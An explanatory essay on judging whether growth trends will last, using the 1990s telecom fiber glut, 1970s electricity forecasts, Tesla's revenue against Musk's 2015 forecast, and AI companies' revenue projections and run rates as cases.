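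Skeptics published evidence against the growth claims. In October 1998, six months after the Commerce Department's report, Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that WorldCom claimed tenfold growth in bandwidth while its internet revenue was only doubling each year. Its prices had not fallen, so customers could hardly have been buying ten times as much. In March 2000 the chairman of London's internet exchange, where carriers hand traffic to one another, also claimed that traffic was doubling about every hundred days. Odlyzko checked the exchange's website for *Internet growth myths* and found that it implied a doubling time of 180 to 230 days.

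### The fiber glut

Carriers made the error worse by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only about 10% of American long-distance bandwidth. Phone calls took up 45% and grew 10% a year, and companies' private data lines took up the other 45% and grew 40% a year. If internet traffic doubled each year, 100 units of bandwidth would become 66 units of phone calls, 173 of private lines and 160 of internet traffic after four years, so total demand grew about 4x.

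Odlyzko estimates that potential capacity grew about 500x in the same four years. Carriers increased their miles of fiber fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colors of light down one strand let each strand carry about 100 times as much. If the claim of 12.5x annual growth had been right, internet traffic alone would have raised the country's total demand about 2,500x, and a 500x increase in capacity would not have been enough.

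Companies spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fiber around the world in the two years to mid-2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Odlyzko's *Technology manias* (2008) put total investment in the American telecom bubble at about $150 billion and judged the part spent on long-distance fiber, about $100 billion, to be wasted. Dreazen reported that carriers were using 2.7% of the fiber in the ground, and that the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years.

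The 2.7% figure makes the carriers' mistake look slightly worse than it was. Digging the trench costs far more than the fiber, so a sensible carrier lays many spare strands at once and buys the expensive equipment to light them later. Some carriers that seemed to be building national networks were also swapping or leasing space on one another's lines. Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that entry was excessive only if those shared lines are counted. But the price collapse is good evidence of a glut however one counts the strands.

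The glut ruined companies that had believed the claim and at least one that had not. Global Crossing laid the first transatlantic cable that did not belong to a group of established phone companies. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023) reports that the company planned for demand to double each year, which Odlyzko learned while advising on lawsuits after the crash. That forecast was right, but the company wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals got all three, and many were building for growth of 10x a year.

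If a carrier sells twice as much each year while its prices fall 65% a year, its revenue falls 30% a year. Global Crossing had also expanded into land networks, and it later got into trouble over its accounting. Once worth more than $50 billion, it went bankrupt in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

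The 100-day claim was not the only cause of the boom. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003) that the boom makes sense only in light of new technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Congress had opened phone markets to competition in 1996, and companies could raise money cheaply. The 100-day claim gave them a reason to think they could not lay too much fiber.

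Internet traffic kept growing and eventually used much of what carriers had laid. But capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, so demand would have needed seven more years of doubling to catch up, or 14 years at the 40% growth that one WorldCom executive expected for 2003. Companies with billions in debt could not wait that long. Odlyzko's impression is that carriers never lit much of the fiber laid around 2000 because better fiber became available, and that they pulled the new fiber through empty ducts left over from the boom.

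Most of the people who gained had bought late or sold early. Singapore's ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003). Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value, but the company survived with $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett. It then bought weaker rivals and took over Global Crossing in 2011. Global Crossing's founder, Gary Winnick, sold more than $700 million of shares before the collapse. Cheap bandwidth also helped video sites, call centers in India and other companies that had not paid for the cables, as well as their customers.

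### Electricity in the 1970s

Unlike the 100-day claim, the growth rate the electricity industry relied on came from decades of accurate measurements. American electricity use had grown about 7% a year since the Second World War, doubling every ten years, and world use had grown at about the same rate. In 1956 the United Nations forecast growth of more than 7% a year to 1975, and its forecast for 1975 turned out only 7% too low, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Its forecast for 2000 was almost 49% too high.

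The oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices, and in 1974 American electricity demand fell for the first time in a generation. Demand grew 6% in 1976 and 5% in 1977, so a utility could reasonably have thought the 1974 drop was temporary. Each year the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that coordinates the grid, added up utilities' ten-year forecasts. NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, charted the forecasts made from 1977 on. The table compares them with actual growth in electricity sales over the following ten years, from US government data.

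| Forecast made in | Forecast growth a year | Ten-year multiplier at that rate | Actual ten-year multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 1.74x | 1.26x |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 1.48x | 1.30x |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 1.32x | 1.33x |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 1.24x | 1.30x |
| 1990 | 2.0% | 1.22x | 1.26x |

Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that the projected growth rate came down every year. Forecasters who revise in the same direction year after year are adjusting too slowly, like the solar forecasters who kept revising upward. By the mid-1980s they had gone slightly too far, and the forecasts were a little low. (Whether NERC went on underestimating growth was still a matter of dispute in the trade press in 2004.)

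Several things slowed demand at once. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the slowdown to a weaker economy and higher electricity prices, which either lasted longer or reduced demand more than utilities expected. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, stress that forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would learn to use energy. In 1972, Duane Chapman, Timothy Tyrrell and Timothy Mount had already argued in *Science* that rising prices would hold growth well below the official forecasts.

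Large power plants took about ten years to build, so utilities had to order them based on ten-year forecasts. A utility that expected 7% growth a year from 1973 would have planned for demand to rise 97% by 1983, but sales rose only 26%. The forecast of total demand was 57% too high, but the forecast increase, which determines how many new plants to order, was almost four times the actual increase. Nationally, the gap between forecast and actual demand equaled the yearly output of about 230 large nuclear reactors running at 60% of capacity.

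American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. Weak demand growth was one reason, along with high interest rates, soaring construction costs, and tighter safety rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But if demand had grown 7% a year, utilities would have needed the plants anyway and could have spread the cost over many more customers.

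### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The worst failure was in the Pacific Northwest, where dams had long supplied cheap power. In 1976 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold the region's power, warned local utilities that it might not be able to meet their growing needs after 1983. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, was already building three nuclear plants and decided to add two more. Eighty-eight utilities promised to pay the debt for Plants 4 and 5 whether or not the plants ever produced electricity.

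In 1976 Seattle's city council voted not to join. The city utility had commissioned its own study of future demand, which concluded that growth would be slower and that saving electricity would cost less than building plants.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. As the bills came in, electricity prices rose several-fold and customers used less, which reduced the demand that was supposed to pay for the plants. The system abandoned Plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, and the next month the system defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Bondholders recovered only part of their money. Only Plant 2 opened, but Bonneville's customers went on paying for the unfinished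 Plants 1 and 3.

### Why so many builders made the same mistake

In both industries, dozens of companies relied on one growth rate that few of them had checked. Their agreement was no evidence that the rate was right, because they had taken it from the same source. Anyone with a few years of traffic data could have disproved the 100-day claim, but the 7% rate would have easily passed a similar check against past data. Testing it meant asking what had produced it, as Seattle and the *Science* economists did. The growth had come largely from decades of falling electricity prices.

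The assets took years to build and were meant to last for decades, so the companies had committed most of the money before they could learn much about whether demand would grow as expected. After one year, demand growing 2.3% a year is less than 5% below demand growing 7%, and a mild winter or a recession can explain that gap.

Competition then made the error worse for the carriers. Suppose demand will grow 32x and five carriers each build enough to serve 40% of it, a reasonable goal for any one of them. Together they have built twice the capacity needed, even though each has the right growth rate. Global Crossing's forecast could not protect it because the price depended on what everybody else had built. Utilities had local monopolies, so a neighbor's overbuilding did not ruin them, and they could often make their customers pay for their own.

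### Checking the data-center forecasts

American electricity use barely grew between 2007 and 2021, but utilities now expect rapid growth, mainly from data centers and largely because of AI companies' spending commitments. In *Load Growth Fever, LNG, and the Risk of Higher Electric Rates*, O'Leary (2025) argues that the industry has a record of exaggerated forecasts, especially PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The brief comes from the Ohio River Valley Institute, which opposes building more gas plants. The US Energy Information Administration also compares its own past projections with what happened, most recently in *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026).

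During the internet boom, a widely quoted figure had the internet using 8% of American electricity. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2002 review of energy forecasts, and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the true share at about 1%. According to ClickZ, the 8% figure and the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days were two myths that helped justify the fiber boom.

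This time much of the growth has already happened. The same laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers' electricity use had tripled from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, and projected that it would reach 325 to 580 by 2028. The low end of that range continues the 2014 to 2023 growth rate of 13% a year. A utility that plans for the high end is assuming that the rate will double to 27%.

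Utilities also have to work out how many proposed data centers are real, because developers often request power for a single project from several utilities. In 2025 Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio require new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

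## How can one check whether a trend will last?

In February 2015 Elon Musk described how Tesla could become as valuable as Apple, which that week had become the first company worth $700 billion. Tesla's sales would grow 50% a year for ten years from about $6 billion, profit would be 10% of sales, and investors would pay 20 times the profit. That decade is over, so Musk's forecast is a good test of the checks a forecaster could have made at the time.

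It makes sense to check the growth figure first, then comparable cases, and then the causes of the growth. The first two checks are quick and sometimes enough to reject a forecast. Starting with the causes is also risky, because people given a vivid description of a particular case tend to ignore base rates.

### Is the figure right?

A forecaster should find out where a number came from, what it measures and whether its parts are consistent. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days would have failed this check, because it came from one carrier and described, at best, the capacity of that carrier's lines.

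Quartz's *Elon Musk is right* quotes Musk as saying 50% a year, but Fortune (2015) printed the same remark with 30%. Arithmetic shows that 50% is correct. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise Tesla's sales from $6 billion to $346 billion. If profit were a tenth of sales and the company were valued at 20 times profit, it would be worth $692 billion, as CNN Money's *Elon Musk's 'insane' call* (2015) worked out. Growth of 30% gives sales of only $83 billion and a value of $165 billion. Business Standard's *All the cars in China* starts from 30%, notes that Tesla would need more than 15 years to reach $700 billion at that rate, and concludes that it would have to grow 50% a year.

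The $6 billion figure was also a forecast. Tesla reported 2015 sales of $4.0 billion under standard accounting rules, and about $5.3 billion on its own measure, which counted some cars that the rules treated as leased. Reaching $346 billion from $4.0 billion takes growth of 56% a year for ten years.

This check finds errors in the growth figure, but an accurate figure can still be a poor guide to future growth. American utilities measured their 7% growth accurately for decades before it stopped.

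### What happened to similar companies?

The next step is to choose a reference class and look at the whole spread of outcomes. In the data from Mauboussin and colleagues, the median company that started at Tesla's size grew 3.7% a year after inflation, and none reached 35%. Only 26 of the 3,898 ten-year periods had growth above 25%.

Apple was the obvious precedent for anyone who thought Tesla might be special. Its sales grew from $6.2 billion in 2003 to $171 billion in 2013, thanks to the iPod, the iPhone and the iPad. That is 28x in ten years, or 39% a year, whereas Musk's plan for Tesla required 58x.

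There is some evidence that thinking about past cases changes forecasts. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment by Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer, who asked private equity investors to predict the return on a deal they were considering. The average prediction was almost 30%. The researchers then asked them to recall two similar past deals and write down their returns, which averaged about 20%. Nobody had predicted a lower return for the new deal than for the old ones. When the investors could revise their predictions, more than 80% of those who had predicted a higher return for the new deal than for the old ones lowered it. The comparison made them less optimistic, but the experiment does not show that it made them more accurate. The investors also chose the past deals from memory, which may favor the ones that went well.

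Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Most companies with $6 billion in sales are mature businesses, but Tesla's sales had grown 29x in the previous five years. Lovallo and colleagues recommend keeping a large class but giving more weight to the cases most like the one being forecast. Tesla had too few close matches for this to help much.

### How far should the past rate be pulled back?

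The class median doesn't reflect a company's own record. The regression rule gives that record some weight, but its r has to be estimated from data on the same quantity over the right length of time.

Mauboussin and colleagues show why the length of the interval matters, using companies' cash returns on the money invested in them. Among makers of everyday goods such as food and soap, the correlation between one year's return and the next is 0.89. If the same fade repeated each year, 0.89⁴, or 63%, of the above-average part of a high return would remain after four years. The correlation they measured over four years was 0.78. Temporary noise lowers the one-year correlation but doesn't build up over time, so compounding that correlation exaggerates the long-run fade.

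Some quantities also persist more than others. The correlation over five years is 0.82 for gross profit relative to assets, but only 0.19 for sales growth in successive five-year periods. O'Reilly's *Forecasting Growth* also concludes that companies' profitability persists over five to ten years but their growth doesn't, and that few companies keep up exceptional growth beyond five years. It is therefore much safer to expect a very profitable company to stay profitable than to expect a fast-growing one to keep growing.

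Tesla's sales rose from $112 million in 2009 to $3.2 billion in 2014, or about 92% a year after inflation. The rule gives

3.7 + 0.19 × (92 − 3.7) = about 20% a year

Over the whole decade, that rate takes $6 billion to about $52 billion in 2025 dollars. But Mauboussin and colleagues estimated r after capping the most extreme 2% of growth rates at each end, and the upper cap was about 38% according to their tables. Capping Tesla's past growth at 38% as well gives 10% a year and about $22 billion. We can't tell from the data which version is better, because hardly any company of Tesla's size had ever grown that fast. The rule works well for ordinary companies, but it is guesswork for companies with extreme growth, the ones people most want to forecast.

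The group average can also change. Average returns among energy companies vary with the oil price, for example, so a forecaster who adjusts an estimate for an energy company toward its sector's past average may be using the wrong average.

### Letting the growth rate fade

The regression rule replaces one constant rate with a lower one. A damped trend instead reduces the growth rate a little each period. On a logarithmic scale, if a quantity x has just grown at the rate g, the forecast h years ahead is

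ln(forecast) = ln(x) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × ln(1 + g)

The damping factor φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.9, the logarithm grows 90% as much in the first forecast year as it did in the latest year, 81% as much in the second, and so on. The sum in brackets equals φ × (1 − φ^h) / (1 − φ), so the forecast levels off at x × (1 + g)^(φ / (1 − φ)). The table shows the forecast multiplier for a quantity that doubled last year.

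| Years ahead | φ = 0.7 | φ = 0.9 | No damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 3 | 2.9x | 5.4x | 8x |
| 5 | 3.8x | 13x | 32x |
| 10 | 4.8x | 58x | 1,024x |
| Eventual limit | 5.0x | 512x | None |

A small change in φ makes a large difference over ten years. If Musk's 50% is the starting rate, Tesla's projected 2025 sales are $15 billion with φ at 0.7, $65 billion with φ at 0.9 and $346 billion with no damping. A forecaster with a long record can estimate φ by finding the value that would have best predicted past data, but Tesla's record in 2015 was much too short for that.

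The evidence for damping comes mostly from forecasts over months or a few years. In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series, including company sales, industry sales and population figures, and found that those that continued a straight-line trend usually overshot. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor to one of those methods and tested it on the same series. They hid the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, fitted the models to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the hidden data.

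The average forecast error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The difference was small one step ahead (8.3% with damping, 8.7% without) and larger 18 steps ahead (21.7% with damping, 24.8% without).

The model's results on yearly data matter for ten-year forecasts. In a sample of 111 series, it damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had strong trends. On the yearly data, it was about as accurate as the undamped version. A commercial system built by Rudolf Lewandowski damped every trend and made some extremely large errors when the growth was real.

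The Theta method won Makridakis's third forecasting competition, published in 2000, which used 3,003 series. Gardner describes the method as simple smoothing plus half the slope of a line through the data, so it shrinks the trend, as the damped trend method does. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that the damped model reduced the trend in 84% of these series, and that in about half of those the remaining trend was negligible. Gardner calls the damped trend the most accurate extrapolation method on average, but he is hardly neutral, as one of its inventors, and he accepts that it can forecast too low when a trend is strong.

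The fourth competition used 100,000 series. According to *Forecasting*, machine learning models that studied each series separately did worse than simple statistical methods, including damped trends. The two best entries used machine learning to find patterns across many series. Learning from other series is similar to using a reference class, so the result supports using base rates as well as computing power. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), which covers retail sales, still describes the damped trend as hard to outperform.

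These contests show that damping is a good default, but they don't show that it works for ten-year growth multipliers. The yearly forecasts in Gardner and McKenzie's test went only six years ahead. Their method also damped the amount added each period, while the formula above damps a percentage rate. The formula also pulls growth to zero, although most companies' sales grow along with the economy. A forecaster can fix that by damping only the part of the growth rate that exceeds the average.

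### Does the age of a trend matter?

Some people try to judge how long a trend will last from how long it has already lasted. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for doing this in the journal *Nature*. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that

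chance that it lasts at least Y times its present age longer = 1 / (1 + Y)

A trend observed at a random point in its lifetime has a 50% chance of at least doubling its present age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

The Lindy effect is a similar idea, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed one another's careers. Nassim Taleb popularized it in *Antifragile* (2012) for things that don't wear out, such as books and technologies. On this view, a book that has been in print for 50 years can be expected to stay in print for about another 50. If the chance of lasting beyond age t falls as 1/t^α, the expected remaining life is t / (α − 1), which equals the present age when α is 2.

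In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores what people know about how long things usually last. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs more than ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. The rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living that long, far higher than people who know dogs would estimate. Gott did not take the bet.

Growth streaks are another test of Gott's rule. In the data from Chan and colleagues, 6.3% of companies had above-median sales growth for five years in a row and 0.9% for ten. So about 14% of the companies that reached five years made it to ten, while the rule predicts 50%. The same data show a small Lindy effect, since a streak's chance of surviving each year was about 61% between the third year and the fifth, and about 68% between the fifth and the tenth. Companies themselves don't seem to follow the rule at all. In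 *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that American public companies disappeared at about the same rate whatever their age, with half gone in roughly ten years.

An older trend can even be less likely to last, since a trend approaching a ceiling has less time left each year. Gott's rule, which predicts a trend's remaining life from its age alone, is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but its answer is very vague. For a trend that has lasted ten years, its 95% range runs from three more months to 390 more years.

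### What produced the growth?

A forecaster can split most quantities into factors that multiply together and ask whether each factor can keep growing. A carmaker's sales are roughly the number of cars times the average price. Tesla delivered about 32,000 cars in 2014 for around $100,000 each. Musk's forecast of 50% growth a year implied sales of $346 billion after ten years. At $100,000 a car, Tesla would have to sell 3.5 million cars a year, when the whole BMW group sold 2.1 million. At $40,000, about what a cheaper model might cost, it would have to sell 8.7 million, not far below the 10 million or so sold by Toyota, the world's largest carmaker. Reaching that size in ten years isn't impossible, but it is a much more concrete claim than 50% growth a year.

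There is some evidence that experts are better at judging what drives growth than at forecasting the result. They tend to do poorly when they predict costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customizing. The researchers used past data to convert those ratings into experience rates, which measure how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. For three technologies with known histories (solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants), the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. But three technologies is a small test, and wide ranges are more likely to overlap the actual costs.

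This method's weakness is that small errors multiply. If a forecast has four factors and each is 20% too high, the result is about 2.1 times the true value, even though every assumption looked reasonable. A forecaster can also miss a driver altogether, because a company may find a new business that nobody had thought of.

### Which curve predicts data it hasn't seen?

Almost any flexible curve fits the past, so forecasters fit each curve to the early part of the record and check how well it predicts the rest.

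Suppose someone in early 2015 had hidden Tesla's 2013 and 2014 sales and extrapolated the growth rate from 2009 to 2012. They would have forecast sales of about $1 billion for 2014. Actual sales were $3.2 billion, because Tesla launched its Model S sedan in 2012. If they had hidden only 2014 and extrapolated the previous year's growth of 4.9x, they would have forecast $9.8 billion. Looking at most two years ahead, one forecast was about three times too low and the other about three times too high, which was a good reason to distrust any ten-year extrapolation of Tesla's sales.

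Farmer and Lafond ran this kind of test on a much larger scale, with the costs of 53 technologies. For each technology, they pretended to be in every possible past year, estimated the trend from the last five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. In their model, a random walk with drift, yearly shocks accumulate, whereas in a straight-line fit the cost is expected to return to the line after a shock. The random walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

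The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as this model's formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of history, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. So a forecaster who relies on the latest year or two because they seem most relevant discards useful information, at least for technology costs. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

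Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to a forecast because they knew how large the errors usually were. Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and the trend pointed to about $0.15 in 2030. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Agreement between two forecasting methods is weaker confirmation of a trend than it seems, because both can be wrong in the same way. One common method assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Its main rival, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Forecasts can also differ when their main assumption is the same. *The structure of technological learning* applied one learning rate to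 the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, and got very different costs depending on whether it assumed that experience with one design or region lowers costs in others.

Testing on hidden data can also mislead a forecaster who tries 50 curves and keeps the best, because that curve will have done well partly by luck. And testing a ten-year forecast this way takes well over ten years of data, which new companies and technologies don't have.

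### Trend lines against experts

Simple extrapolation often beats expert opinion, at least for the cost of technologies. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues checked experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, and trend-model forecasts based on data available at the time, against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

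In five of the six cases, costs fell faster than either method had predicted, probably because governments and markets pushed the whole energy sector to change. The researchers said in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covered at most ten years and a few related technologies, so it doesn't show that models are better in general.

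Detailed expert models have had the same trouble. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, which uses methods tested on more than 50 technologies, notes that most energy-economy models overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. Experts can also underestimate costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were about three times too low for decades.

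Experts lose to trend models partly because they are overconfident. Mauboussin and colleagues cite a study that asked chief financial officers for a range in which they were 80% sure the stock market's growth would fall. Growth fell within their ranges only a third of the time. A trend model with error bars based on past misses isn't biased by a preference for one outcome.

But which quantity a forecaster extrapolates matters more than whether people or models make the forecast. In the same 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar energy use and found that solar could provide 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The forecast of solar's share will therefore be several times too high, although costs have fallen at least as fast as their past trend implied.

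AI research has examples of both kinds of failure. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition math problems by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, so anyone extending the trend would have missed the jump that December, when an OpenAI model scored about 76%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) fairly concludes that extrapolation has performed reasonably well but cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

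### What would show that growth is slowing?

The last step is to write down in advance which results would count against the forecast. Otherwise forecasters can easily explain away each bad year, as America's utilities did after 1974.

Yearly sales totals are slow to show whether growth will last. Suppose one forecaster expects sales to grow by a steady 50% a year, and another expects that growth rate to shrink by a tenth each year. If random shocks move sales by about 20% in a typical year, the gap between the two forecasts exceeds the accumulated effect of those shocks only in the fifth year, when a company may already have built several factories.

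Tesla's sales in billions of dollars show how misleading the totals can be:

| Year | Musk's goal | The goal's growth rate damped by 0.9 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2018 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| 2020 | 46 | 27 | 32 |
| 2022 | 103 | 40 | 81 |
| 2024 | 231 | 56 | 98 |
| 2025 | 346 | 65 | 95 |

In 2018 Tesla was ahead of Musk's goal. In 2022 it was only about 20% behind, and its sales grew 51% that year. Growth then fell to 19% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, and in 2025, according to DW, the company's annual revenue fell for the first time.

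Suppose a forecaster had decided in 2015 to abandon the 50% forecast after two years in a row with sales growth below 25%. They would have abandoned it at the end of 2024. A rule that required only one such year would have led them to abandon it in 2019, when sales grew 15%, but sales then grew 71% in 2021. A quicker rule raises more false alarms, so a forecaster has to decide whether it is worse to abandon a forecast too early or too late.

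Watching what drives the growth gives an earlier warning. Tesla cut its prices sharply in January 2023. It delivered 38% more cars that year, but its revenue grew only half as fast. A forecaster who had listed "Tesla has to cut prices to keep growing" as a warning sign would have seen it almost two years before the two-year rule worked. It is hard to know in advance which signs matter, because a falling price can mean that demand is running out, but it can also open a larger market, as it did for solar panels.

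### How the Tesla forecasts turned out

Tesla's 2025 sales were $94.8 billion, according to annual report figures in edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*. That is 15.8 times the $6 billion Musk started from, or growth of 32% a year.

| Forecast | Sales in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 50% a year | $346 billion | 3.6 times too high |
| The 30% a year that Fortune printed | $83 billion | 1.1 times too low |
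| 50%, damped by 0.9 | $65 billion | 1.5 times too low |
| Regression rule, full past growth | $52 billion | 1.8 times too low |
| Regression rule, past growth capped | $22 billion | 4.4 times too low |
| Median company of Tesla's size | $12 billion | 8 times too low |

The most accurate number was a misprint, and the next best came from the two methods that combined Tesla's own growth with some skepticism. However, the damping factor of 0.9 was only an illustration, and a factor of 0.7 would have produced a forecast of one-sixth of the actual figure.

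The base rate's median missed by a larger factor than Musk's goal did, but by fewer dollars. It was $83 billion too low, while the goal was $251 billion too high. The dollar error may matter more to a company that builds factories for sales that never come. The full range of past outcomes was more useful than the median. Tesla grew about 28% a year after inflation, and 26 of the 3,898 periods (one in 150) had growth above 25%. So the reference class showed that Tesla's actual result was very unlikely but possible, and it had no example near Musk's rate.

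One company can't show which method is best. An outcome with a one-in-150 chance will happen to some companies, and Tesla is a popular example because it was one of them. A fair comparison would apply each method to every company that had $6 billion in sales in 2015, and the median would look much better than it does for Tesla alone.

A single growth rate hides how the sources of Tesla's growth changed. The company sold about 52 times as many cars in 2025 as in 2014, but the average price fell from around $100,000 to around $40,000. Between 2023 and 2025, its revenue from car sales fell from $78.5 billion to $65.8 billion, while sales of batteries and solar equipment rose from $5.5 billion to $12.3 billion. In 2015 a forecaster could have estimated the lower price, but few would have guessed that batteries would supply much of the growth.

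Musk was right about Tesla's value, which passed $700 billion about five years early, as CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Said In 2015 Tesla Could Be Worth $700 Billion* points out. But Tesla's profit in 2025 was $3.8 billion, about a ninth of the $34.6 billion in Musk's calculation. At 20 times its actual profit, the company would have been worth only $76 billion. It reached $700 billion because investors were willing to pay far more than 20 times its profit.

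## Are AI companies an exception to the base rates?

Tesla's growth had only a few precedents among companies of its size, and forecasters judging today's AI companies have none. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forecast that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. That is 39x in five years, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found that no public American company starting with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales had grown that fast for five years.

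Companies of that size grew 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so OpenAI's forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Growth rates don't follow a bell curve, on which a result that far from the average would be practically impossible. About one company in 1,000 grew 55% to 60% a year for five years, while a bell curve would predict almost none.

The forecast is still an outlier when measured from a later year. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and $200 billion in 2030, which is growth of 72.7% a year. No company had grown that fast in more than 16,400 five-year periods that started with revenue of at least $6.5 billion.

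The software company Oracle made a similar forecast for its cloud business, which rents out computing power. It expected revenue to rise from $10 billion in the year to May 2025 to $166 billion five years later, or 75% a year. No company with $5.6 billion or more in sales had grown that fast for five years. Oracle had signed contracts to support its forecast, which most forecasters don't, and Mauboussin and Callahan accept them as a reason to go above the base rate. But the largest of these contracts was a $300 billion deal with OpenAI. Oracle's forecast therefore depends partly on OpenAI's, and if one fails the other probably will too.

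The research group Epoch AI made a separate search in late 2025, looking for American companies that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue without relying on mergers. The quickest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. OpenAI planned to do it in three, by growing 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. Only three companies with more than $10 billion in revenue had ever more than doubled it in a single year: the drugmaker Gilead, the gas exporter Cheniere and Nvidia, which did it twice. Sales at Gilead and Cheniere stalled and then fell over the next two years. (The search relied heavily on asking AI models, with some checking by hand, so it may have missed a case.)

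*Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan's May 2026 follow-up for Morgan Stanley, still calls OpenAI's forecast highly improbable, but adds that nothing in past results makes it unachievable. ChatGPT's rapid adoption, OpenAI's high growth in the latest year, and the fast growth of other companies that rely on intangible assets all count in OpenAI's favor. ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, although many ChatGPT users pay nothing.

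There are two reasons to doubt that AI companies are an exception. The record since 1950 already includes many disruptive inventions, so a new technology alone doesn't justify ignoring the record. Most of the fastest-growing companies in it also grew that fast by buying other companies, which makes OpenAI's kind of growth even rarer than the raw counts suggest.

### What a run rate measures

Most news about AI companies' growth uses run rates. A run rate is recent revenue, such as one month's, scaled up to a full year. It is more current than a yearly total, which matters when sales are doubling every few months, but it is easier to misread.

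The AI company Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by adding 13 times its last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month of subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The result was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $16.96 billion in the quarter to September, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. Both figures can be right because a quarter's total reflects sales in the middle of the quarter, on average, and Anthropic's sales had kept rising since mid-August.

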